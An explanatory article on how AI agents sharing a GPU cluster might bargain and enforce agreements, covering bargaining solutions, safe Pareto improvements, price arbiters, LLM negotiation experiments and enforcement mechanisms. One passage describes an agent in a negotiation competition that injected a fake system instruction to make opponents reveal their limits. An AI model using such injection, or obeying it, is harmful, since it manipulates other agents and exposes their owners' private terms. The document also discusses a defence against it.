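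Both rules pick an efficient split and treat the parties impartially, so swapping the parties' names would only swap their shares. Neither rule depends on the units in which an owner measures its gains. Both assume that the parties can choose any mixture of two possible agreements, which is easy when they are dividing hours. The figures above also assume that each owner values every hour equally. If A needs 65 hours to finish a job before a deadline and can do nothing with fewer, its owner should put the value of the finished work into the formula instead of the hours.

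Under Nash's rule, removing an option that nobody ends up choosing never changes the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped this condition and required instead that a party never lose when its own options improve and the other party's best case stays the same. The table shows what each rule gives A and B if B could use more or fewer hours than 40.

| Most hours B can use | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
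|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 and 30 | 74 and 26 |
| 40 | 60 and 40 | 69 and 31 |
| 45 | 55 and 45 | 67 and 33 |
| 80 | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 |

Once B can use 45 hours, being able to use more doesn't change its share under Nash's solution, because B would not get those extra hours anyway. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's share keeps growing until B can use 80 hours, when its largest possible gain equals A's. The choice between the two solutions for the cluster, which differ by nine hours, therefore depends on whether B should get less because it can use less.

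Nash's rule can also leave a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose two parties get nothing without an agreement and can choose payoffs of 0 and 100, 75 and 75, or 100 and 0, or any mixture of these. Nash's rule gives each of them 75. If payoffs of 100 and 70 become available, the rule switches to them, since the product of the payoffs rises from 5,625 to 7,000. The second party loses 5, even though it could now get more than before at almost every level of the first party's payoff. With the new option, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party about 77.

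Stastny and colleagues overstate what the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule guarantees when they say that better options leave nobody worse off. In the cluster example, A's share falls from 69 to 55 hours if B becomes able to use 80 hours.

Two other common rules add little here. An egalitarian rule, which picks the efficient split with the largest possible gain for whoever gains least, also gives 60 and 40. A utilitarian rule maximises the total, but the total is 100 at every efficient split, so it doesn't choose between them. The rules are still useful for excluding extreme demands, since an owner who asks for 85 hours can't justify it with the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule.

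Both main rules reward a party for doing well in the breakdown. If A got 50 hours in the trial and B got 5, Nash's rule would give A 72.5 hours and B 27.5. So an owner who knows that the trial will determine the shares has a reason to make its agent scramble harder during it. The owners could avoid this by running the trial before they decide to base the shares on it, but only once.

### When the agents follow different rules

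Suppose each owner builds its preferred rule into its agent, Kalai–Smorodinsky for A and Nash for B. A demands 69 hours and B demands 40. The demands total 109 hours, nine more than are available, so the agents reach no agreement and fall back to 20 hours for A and 10 for B. Together they lose 70 hours.

Each agent asked for what a respectable standard of fairness gives it, so neither was greedy. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, in which the parties apply different principles to choose among agreements that would benefit them all. They had in mind companies that train their systems separately and never discuss which principle the systems should follow.

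In a simple example, two players choose between two options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first option pays them 4 and 1, and the second pays them 2 each. Different principles support each of three choices. The first option has the larger total, the second is more equal, and a coin toss between them, which pays 3 and 1.5 on average, is best by Nash's rule.

The researchers then trained pairs of learning agents in four games and compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. Two of the games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents usually found it. The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems, in which separately trained agents that followed the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different standards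 did much worse.

One of the bargaining games shows how such a disagreement can turn into a conflict. Two players move around a grid and collect coins. They must step on some coins together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Other coins benefit only the player who takes them. Under an egalitarian standard, the disadvantaged player is sometimes allowed to take one of these. An agent that followed the utilitarian standard classified some of its partner's moves as cheating and punished them, although the partner was also following an impartial standard. A could likewise mistake B's use of a 40th hour on the cluster for a breach.

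As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. When an agent detected that its partner was following another standard, it drew a new one from its own list. It punished only behaviour that a difference in standards couldn't explain. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

An agent that accepts either of two standards, however, ends up with the one its partner insists on. If A accepts both rules for the cluster and B accepts only Nash's, the result is 60 and 40. A's owner could therefore gain by deleting Nash's rule from A's list, and B's owner has the same reason to delete the other rule from B's. If both owners do this, the demands again total 109.

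The owners could toss a coin between the two rules, which would give A 64.5 hours and B 35.5 on average. In a symmetric bargaining problem, every impartial standard recommends a fair coin. This doesn't hold for the cluster, because B's limited capacity makes the parties different. An owner could also refuse the coin for the same reasons it refuses the other owner's rule. The owners would be safer agreeing on one rule, including how to measure the breakdown and best cases, before they let the agents negotiate.

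### Making a clash less costly

Owners who can't agree on a split may still be able to agree on how to make a failed negotiation less wasteful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 as the safe Pareto improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes it as a change that the parties bind themselves to in advance and that leaves everyone at least as well off however the negotiation goes. The parties don't need to predict who would have won, which helps because each side may expect to win, or claim to.

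On the cluster, the agents could make their demands as before. If the demands totaled 100 hours or less, each agent would get what it asked for. If they totaled more, the scheduler would give A 40 hours and B 25, and leave the other 35 unused. Both agents would still get more than the 20 and 10 hours they would get in the scramble.

#### Why demands may harden

The change is safe only if the agents make the same demands as before, and a milder clash gives them a reason not to. Suppose A either insists on 69 hours or settles for 60, and B either insists on 40 or settles for 31. If both settle, nine hours stay idle. By settling, A gets 60 for certain. By insisting, it gets 69 if B settles and 20 if B insists. If *p* is the probability that B insists, A does better by insisting when

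69 − 49*p* > 60,

that is, when *p* is below 18%. If a clash pays A 40 hours instead of 20, the condition becomes 69 − 29*p* > 60, and A does better by insisting up to a probability of 31%. For B, the corresponding limit rises from 30% to 60%.

This game has an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between insisting and settling. With the old breakdown, B insists 18% of the time and A 30%, so they clash on about one day in eighteen. With the milder one, B insists 31% of the time and A 60%, so they clash on almost one day in five. On average they get exactly the same hours as before, 60 and 31, because the additional clashes cancel the whole benefit of the milder breakdown.

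#### Keeping the bargaining the same

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by changing all the payoffs together. In their version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, both lose 9 if neither swerves. If only one swerves, the daring driver gets 5 and the other 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The players agree in advance to replace every payoff *v* with

0.5*v* + 2.5.

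Each driver now gets −2 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the daring driver still gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 4. No payoff is lower than in the original game. In both versions, a player does better by daring only if the other dares with a probability below one in six, so the change gives players no reason to become bolder. To produce the new payoffs, the players choose symbolic moves and bind themselves to real actions and payments that depend on the result.

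This method can't help A and B. The 69/31 and 60/40 splits both use all 100 hours, so neither can be improved for one agent without hurting the other, and A's 69 and 60 must both stay the same. Any formula of the required kind (a positive multiple of *v* plus a constant) that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, including the 20 hours that A gets in a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove the general result for two-player games, and it holds even if the players can also commit to destroying part of their own payoffs.

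They found a way around the obstacle in which the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how their game ends. With such contracts, a safe improvement exists in nearly every game in which the total payoff can vary. On the cluster, the buyer might pay the owners a little when their agents agree and collect the hours saved when the agents clash, so the buyer would profit from the owners' conflicts.

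Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version suits the cluster better because it relies on delegates. The owners instruct their agents to bargain as though a clash still yielded 20 and 10, while the scheduler actually gives 40 and 25. The agents then have no reason to insist more often, and the owners benefit whenever a clash occurs.

This works only if the scheduler applies the milder result, which the owners can arrange in code, and each owner knows that the other's agent has the agreed instructions. B's owner would gain by secretly telling its agent that a clash is worth 25, because the agent would then insist more often against an opponent that still expects the old breakdown. The owners could publish their agents' programs or rely on later checks, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proposes for commitments of this type. A fixed bargaining program is easier to trust than a language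 model, which might infer from the scheduler's rules that clashes now do less damage.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes bargaining programs that can renegotiate. Each owner submits a program that first bargains in its usual way. If the result would be wasteful and the other program can also renegotiate, both programs switch to a result that is better for both owners. For any given pair of programs, renegotiation can only help. But owners who know about it might submit tougher programs to begin with, so they also need some assurance about the first round of bargaining.

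#### Choosing the replacement

The owners also have to agree on the replacement. Instead of 40 hours for A and 25 for B, A's owner would prefer 55 and 15, while B's would prefer 25 and 30. All of these are better than the old breakdown, but the owners keep the old one if they can't agree. The replacement can't divide all 100 hours between the agents either. If a clash gave A 60 hours and B 40, B could insist on 40 without any risk. Both agents have a reason to settle only if a clash gives A less than 60 hours and B less than 31.

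A third party could make the choice for A and B. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), consider a person who decides which game two others will play and can tell that one game is better for both without predicting how they will play either. The cluster's operator is in this position and could write the milder result into the scheduler's terms of use. A and B would then not need to negotiate, but the operator would govern part of their arrangement.

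### Private limits and false reports

So far, A and B have known each other's limits. In practice, only B's owner knows how many hours B can use, and only A's owner knows how much A's work is worth. Both bargaining rules depend on figures like these, and an owner may gain by reporting false ones.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that hidden limits can make some waste unavoidable. They considered a buyer and a seller who bargain over one item. Each side knows only its own limit, and neither can be sure that the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Their theorem says that no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

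- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- Neither side gains by acting as if it had a different limit.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

The reason is that a seller who admits to a low limit gives up the chance of a higher price, and a buyer who admits to a high limit loses out in the same way. To get honest answers, a procedure has to compensate both, and over all the cases that might arise the compensation adds up to more than the trades are worth.

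#### A price arbiter

*A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the consulting firm Cognizant, describes a program that sets prices between AI agents. The buyer's side gives the program a secret ceiling and the seller's side a secret floor. Ordinary code supplies these numbers, so the language models that search for products and talk to one another can't change them. If the catalogue price is below the ceiling, the program lowers the ceiling to match. If the floor is still no higher than the ceiling, it sets the price halfway between them, which is Nash's bargaining solution for two parties who care only about money.

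In Cognizant's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050. The seller will accept no less than $910 and the buyer will pay no more than $1,000. They agree on $955, halfway between those limits. If the buyer's limit were $900, there would be no deal.

Now suppose the seller falsely reports a floor of $960. The price rises to $980, and the seller earns $25 more. But if the buyer's ceiling had been $950, the lie would have prevented a sale that an honest seller would have made at $930. Cognizant acknowledges that its arbiter doesn't stop parties from misreporting their limits.

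Suppose a seller's floor and a buyer's ceiling are each equally likely to be anywhere from $900 to $1,000, and both sides know this. In one equilibrium of the midpoint rule, a seller with a floor of $910 reports about $932 and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 reports $975. They trade at about $953, close to the price that honest reports would give. But exaggeration on both sides blocks every trade in which the buyer's ceiling is less than $25 above the seller's floor, and the two sides lose about 16% of the gains they could have made. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case.

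The price also reveals the seller's floor to the buyer. A buyer who reported a ceiling of $1,000 and sees a price of $955 can double the price, subtract the ceiling and get the seller's floor of $910. The buyer could then decline the offer and return with a ceiling of $910. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later version, for hotel bookings, that restricts repeated negotiations over identical conditions. A request for slightly different dates would not be identical, so it might avoid the restriction.

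#### False reports on the cluster

The rule determines which false claims would benefit an agent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B gets 39 hours instead of 31 if it claims that it could use 60. The same claim wouldn't help B under Nash's rule, which already gives it all the hours it can use, but A could raise its share from 60 hours to 70 by claiming that it would get 50 if bargaining broke down. Owners who choose Nash's rule should therefore rely on measurements of what each agent would get if bargaining broke down. Those who choose the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also need evidence of how many hours each agent can use, such as logs of completed jobs.

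Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies where the parties can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile, so it doesn't mean that the cluster must waste hours. A and B know that almost any agreement beats a scramble that wastes 70 hours. A fixed split of 65 and 35 requires no reports, so neither can gain by lying. The difficulty returns when needs vary from day to day. If B has only ten hours of work on Tuesday, the fixed split leaves 25 hours idle unless B lets A have them. The two must then bargain over what A owes in return, and neither knows what the hours are worth to the other.

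The fixed split helps with that too. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that the impossibility depends on one side owning everything at the start. If the parties begin with fairly equal shares, a suitable system of payments can move the resource to whoever values it most without rewarding lies. This is a reason to give each agent a default share that it can trade, rather than have the agents bargain for everything afresh each day.

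### How language models bargain

Agents built on language models argue, flatter and bluff instead of applying a formula, and they may unintentionally reveal their limits. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, using a competition led by MIT researchers. The 253 participants each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job contract and the price of a chair. The preprint reports about 120,000 negotiations. The study later appeared in the journal *PNAS*, and its press release gives a total of more than 180,000 (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

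The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much warmth and dominance each set of instructions called for. Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often. They also earned more points overall in the negotiations over leases and jobs, which involved several issues, because fewer of their negotiations failed. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents earned more. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to the press release, so many opponents walked away that it had trouble earning much.

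The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to prepare before each negotiation by writing out its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. It also had safeguards to keep these notes from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", claimed the most value by a method that would not work on people. It sent its opponent a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked for three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Many opponents complied. Agents that dealt with it rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which lowered its overall rank. An owner can protect against this trick by keeping the agent's limits in separate code, as Cognizant does, so that the language model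 doesn't have them to reveal.

#### Stronger and weaker models

All the agents in the competition used the same model, so its results can't show whether a better model wins better terms. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on this question. The company gave each of 69 employees an agent and a $100 budget. After a short initial interview, the agents traded the employees' belongings without human involvement. In the market whose trades the employees actually carried out, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

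Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of this market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than those with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of the median. One employee's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it and $38 when a Haiku agent was.

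The employees with weaker agents mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated deals made by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku.

Instructions mattered much less. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for this, Anthropic found that aggression had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

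Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment, supports the same conclusion. Employees in six offices sent agents to exchange books for them. Anthropic then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. The Insider reports that the agents with the toughest instructions did slightly better, while cooperative ones sometimes accepted a worse book so that everyone would get a book.

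Agents in the book exchange also had limited information about their owners' preferences, a problem that bargaining skill can't solve. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent could correctly predict which of two books the owner would prefer in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to this limited information rather than to how the agents traded. An agent that bargains for GPU-hours needs information about how urgent its owner's jobs are, or it may bargain hard for hours that the owner would gladly have sold.

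One company ran these experiments with its own models and staff, and newer models have since replaced the ones that produced the dollar figures. The competition and Project Deal also seem to have conflicting results on the effect of instructions. This may be partly because the competition's participants wrote and refined entire strategies, while Anthropic's employees mostly asked for a tough or friendly style. The finding that stronger models have an advantage is better supported, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare sales of the same items.

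### From prices to shared machines

None of these experiments had agents divide a resource that they would go on sharing. Buyers and sellers who fail to agree can usually look for someone else to deal with, but A and B would still be on the same cluster the next day, getting 20 and 10 hours. Walking away from a ruthless opponent was a good response in the competition, but either A or B would lose a lot by doing it. Ruthless agents may therefore do better on a cluster than they did in the competition.

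A seller who gives away $3 on a bicycle loses it once, but an agent that concedes three GPU-hours a day has given up 1,095 after a year. However, the agents can also punish or reward each other later, which the one-off negotiations in the competition did not allow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that current agents work well with other agents they can treat as tools but struggle with those they must treat as lasting peers with goals of their own, as A and B must treat each other. The owners also need some way to enforce a split of GPU-hours, because either agent can break it on any day, whereas a sale is complete once the goods and the money have changed hands.

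Shared resources often have more than two users. Two agents on a cluster can agree on a split that leaves a third with almost nothing, whereas a deal between two agents in a market mostly doesn't affect the others. The owners can extend Nash's formula to three parties by multiplying three gains instead of two, but this doesn't stop two of the parties from making a separate deal.

The advantage of stronger models probably carries over, because it doesn't depend on the goods being bicycles or books. The owners can test for it by copying Anthropic's design. They have the agents negotiate the split several times, then swap the models between the two sides, keep each side's needs and limits the same, and repeat the negotiations. If A gets 69 hours with the stronger model and 62 with the weaker one, the seven-hour difference comes from bargaining skill rather than need. The owners could remove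 that advantage by having fixed code calculate the split from an agreed rule, and each side would then put its effort into the figures it reports instead of into persuasion.

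## Making the agreement binding

If the owners settle on Nash's split of 60 hours for A and 40 for B, only A has a reason to cheat, as the table shows. The payoffs are in useful GPU-hours and use the same assumptions as for the split of 70 and 30.

| | B keeps to its share | B takes what it can |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | A 60, B 40 | A 15, B 40 |
| **A takes what it can** | A 75, B 5 | A 20, B 10 |

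A's owner may intend to honour the split, but B's owner can't verify that, so B's owner needs a commitment, meaning a way of binding A's future conduct that B can rely on. A commitment can come from repeated dealings, reputation, a mediator program, a contract, or programs that read one another's code.

### Repeated dealings

The simplest arrangement needs only a usage log that both agents can read. They keep to the split and check the log every day. If either breaks the agreement, both take what they can from then on. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

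Whether it restrains A depends on A's daily discount factor, *δ*, which also accounts for the chance that the dealings end. If A values tomorrow's hours at 95% of today's and there is a 90% chance that both agents will still be on the cluster then, *δ* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

If A keeps the agreement for good, the total value of its hours is

60 + 60*δ* + 60*δ*² + … = 60/(1 − *δ*).

If it cheats today, it gets 75 hours once and 20 on every later day, which is worth

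75 + 20*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives

60 ≥ 75 − 55*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 15/55 ≈ 0.27.

The 15 is what A gains by cheating for a day, and the 55 is the difference between a day of successful cheating and a day of breakdown. The threshold is low because the breakdown is so bad for A. Even with only a 30% chance of meeting B again tomorrow, A would keep to its share. A milder punishment raises the threshold. If the milder clash from the bargaining stage, which gave A 40 hours, also applied after a breach, A would need a discount factor of 15/35, or 0.43. Late detection also raises the threshold.

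B must also be willing to carry out the threat. It is, because once A is taking what it can, B gets 10 hours by doing the same and 5 by holding back. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the parties would still want to follow their strategies after a breach.

The arrangement fails if A and B know when it will end. On the last day, A has no future cooperation to lose, so it takes what it can. B expects this and has no reason to hold back the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The owners should therefore leave the end date open.

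Mistakes are a more common danger. Under a grim trigger, a single wrong entry in the log ends cooperation forever. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, is more forgiving and can recover, but when both agents use it, one accidental breach may still lead to a long exchange of reprisals.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, measured how much such errors lower the players' scores. They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other player got none. Without errors, pairs of cooperative strategies averaged about 3 points a round. When every action had a 10% chance of being flipped, the average fell to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o's strategies and 2.07 for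 Claude's. Two strategies that kept cooperating despite the errors would have averaged 2.89, so most of the loss came from how the models' strategies behaved rather than from the flips themselves.

#### Bad agreements can last too

By the same calculation, two patient agents could keep to a bad agreement indefinitely. Suppose A and B have settled on 30 hours for A and 20 for B, leaving half of the cluster idle. If A could still seize 75 hours for one day, it would keep to this wasteful split as long as its discount factor was at least 45/55, or 0.82. B could seize 40 hours, and would need a discount factor of at least 20/30, or 0.67.

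More generally, folk theorems show that if the parties are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others can force on it. B can't hold A below 20 hours, because A can always get that much by taking, and A can't hold B below 10. So any feasible split that gives A more than 20 hours and B more than 10 can be an equilibrium. The endless scramble is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are, so the owners still have to choose a good agreement for repetition to enforce.

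Simulations suggest that language models usually reach the better outcomes. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment on written strategies with models from four Chinese companies. Each population had twelve players, split equally between aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and the more successful players replaced the others until one attitude remained. Neutral strategies cooperated almost as readily as cooperative ones. With the standard prompt, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 33% by chance. The highest figure was 23%, for GLM-5.1 after it had criticised and rewritten its own strategies. Because the rate varies between models, an owner should test the particular model its neighbour uses.

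### Reputation

Repeated dealings restrain A only if it keeps meeting B. If A's jobs run on dozens of clusters with a different neighbour each day, B won't get a chance to punish it, but later neighbours can if somebody records how each agent behaves. Before sharing a machine, an agent looks up its neighbour's record. It keeps to the agreed split if the neighbour is in good standing and takes what it can if not.

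Suppose that a fraction *s* of A's future neighbours will know that it has cheated. A gets 20 hours a day next to those that know and 75 next to those it can still cheat, so its average is 75 − 55*s*. It keeps the agreement if

*s* × *δ* ≥ 15/55.

With a discount factor of 0.9, about 30% of neighbours have to know. Where news travels less well than that, cheating pays.

The record also has to show whether overuse was cheating or punishment. Agents punish a cheat by overusing the machine themselves, so if every day of overuse damaged an agent's standing, no agent would want to punish. Under the standing norm, an agent loses its good standing only if it overuses the machine when all its neighbours are in good standing. Applying this rule to an agent requires knowing which neighbours it overused the machine against, how those neighbours had behaved earlier, and towards whom.

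The users must trust whoever keeps the record, and the record must stay attached to the owner, so that replacing A doesn't erase it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that every other user must judge a dispute between two agents correctly, and that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to disrupt everyone's dealings.

### Mediator programs

A mediator program works even if A and B meet only once. Its rules are public, and each agent may hand its decision over to it. For the cluster, the rules could be:

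- If both agents delegate, give A 60 hours and B 40.
- If only one delegates, take as much as possible on its behalf.

If B delegates, A gets 60 hours by delegating but only 20 by taking, because the program then takes on B's behalf too. If B doesn't delegate, A gets the same either way. A therefore never loses by delegating, and the same is true of B. But if neither delegates, neither gains by delegating alone, so the scramble remains an equilibrium here too.

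The owners must trust that the program running is the one they read, that it correctly records who has delegated, and that it controls all the jobs of those who have. An agent that delegates could escape this control by submitting extra jobs through another account.

Rules are harder to write for large groups. If 60 agents share a cluster and the program holds back only when all 60 delegate, one stubborn or faulty agent ends cooperation for everyone. If the program needs only 55, five agents can stay out and take more than their share, and every agent would like to be one of the five. The arrangement can still be stable when exactly 55 delegate, since each of them knows that cooperation would end if it left.

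### Contracts

A contract leaves the agents free to act but attaches payments to what they do. One agent proposes the terms, all of them have to accept, and a system that measures usage then moves the money automatically. Suppose A and B hold credits and each values a credit as much as a GPU-hour. Their contract states that an agent that exceeds its share pays the other 20 credits. Counting hours and credits together, the payoffs become:

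| | B keeps to its share | B takes what it can |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | A 60, B 40 | A 35, B 20 |
| **A takes what it can** | A 55, B 25 | A 20, B 10 |

Each agent now does better by keeping to its share, whatever the other does. Neither has to be patient, and if both behave sensibly, neither pays. Any payment above 15 credits has this effect, because 15 hours is the most A can gain by cheating.

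Mutual acceptance is important because unilateral promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed this in 2005, as Tewolde and colleagues recount.

How the agents arrive at a contract also affects the outcome. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved that if agents can observe everything in their environment and have a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. This is a stronger guarantee than repetition offers, because it excludes the wasteful equilibria. Suppose, for example, that A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B accepts anything better than its 10 hours and A keeps the rest, so A has no reason to propose a contract that wastes hours. But A will offer B barely more than 10 hours and keep almost 90. If B made the offer instead,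 it could take its 40 hours and also charge A almost 40 credits, leaving A barely better off than with the 20 hours it gets in the breakdown. Tewolde and colleagues also note that contract designs that rule out waste can divide the benefits very unequally.

Contracts require accurate measurement, a system that can collect the payment, and something both sides value and can transfer. They fail if an agent has no credits left. They also charge for a breach but don't prevent it. If A has a job worth 100 credits that it must finish tonight, it will overuse the cluster and pay the 20. B may not mind if 20 credits cover its loss, but in the example B loses 35 hours, so the owners should set the payment at 35 or more.

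### Comparing the arrangements with language models

Tewolde and colleagues use the same basic argument to show that all four arrangements can work. Their theorem covers any game that has an equilibrium, such as the scramble, and another outcome that every player prefers. They prove that a mediator or a contract lets the players reach the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition or a sufficiently detailed reputation system does too, provided that another round is likely enough. In each case, the players follow the better plan and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, and it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and refuse every contract.

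To find out whether language models reach the good equilibria, the researchers tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They told each one to maximise its own points and tried every combination of opponents three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2.
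- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices earn both sellers that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so they tend to undercut each other.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players can pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.

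With repetition, the agents saw the last three rounds and had an 80% chance of playing another round. The calculation that gave a threshold of 0.27 for A gives thresholds between 0.25 and 0.63 for these games, so 80% was high enough. With reputation, partners changed every round. One version showed an agent its partner's past rounds, and a fuller version also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners. With mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, then they all voted and played under the winning design.

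The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The columns for individual games show the published payoffs converted to this scale. The last column gives the average after better-scoring models have spread.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | After spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
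| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but achieved only a third of the possible gain in the three-player public goods game. Contracts did best by a wide margin in the public goods game, which is closer than the other games to a cluster with many users.

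Reputation did worst, even though the theorem covers the version with fuller records. Most models began the public goods game by free-riding and the traveler's dilemma by undercutting in 50 to 100% of cases. They were also less cooperative towards a partner that had just cooperated than towards one with no history. The additional records seem to have confused the models, although in theory an agent needs them to tell punishment from cheating.

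Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still picked an action at random to stay unpredictable.

The average score with contracts is high, but scores differed widely between models. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned from full cooperation, because it also collected payments from others, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Owners therefore have reason to check the contracts their own agents sign as well as the total.

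#### When better-scoring models spread

A simulation then modeled users who gradually switch to whichever models earn more. It began with equal shares of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out and the average fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that handled the arrangement badly lost users, and the average rose to 0.99 or more. Reputation could not be tested this way because partners changed constantly, so there were no fixed match-ups to compare.

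The differences between repetition, mediators and contracts therefore nearly disappear once the weak players have gone. They differ in the mixed population because some cope better than others with agents that play badly. A's owner can't replace B's model, so the mixed-population averages are the better guide for the cluster. The simulation also chose among six general-purpose models, none built to exploit the others.

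#### What the test takes for granted

CoopEval assumes perfect enforcement. Once the agents had signed a contract, the software automatically added or subtracted the points, and it also carried out the mediator's moves. No agent could hide an action, refuse to pay or tamper with the program. The score of 0.80 shows that most of these models can write, choose and follow a sensible contract when someone else guarantees it. Repetition needs much less support, since the agents punish one another and only the record of past actions has to be right. If owners can't build a reliable payment system, contracts probably won't have the advantage they had in the test.

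### Programs that read one another's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. He defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs from which no player gains by substituting a different one. For the cluster, both owners could submit this program:

```
program(role, other_program):
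    if other_program is identical to this_program:
        keep to the share for role    # A: 60, B: 40
    else:
        take as much as possible
```

If both submit it, A gets 60 hours and B gets 40. If A's owner submits anything else, B's copy takes as many hours as it can and A gets at most 20. The agents can reach the 60/40 split in a single day, without future dealings to protect, a payment system or a third party. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to 1984 and describes it as the earliest cooperative solution of its kind for the prisoner's dilemma.

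Bad equilibria remain possible here too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players can turn any equilibrium of the original game into a program equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore the other side's code. For example, if both owners submit "always take", neither gains by changing its program alone.

#### A comment is enough to break it

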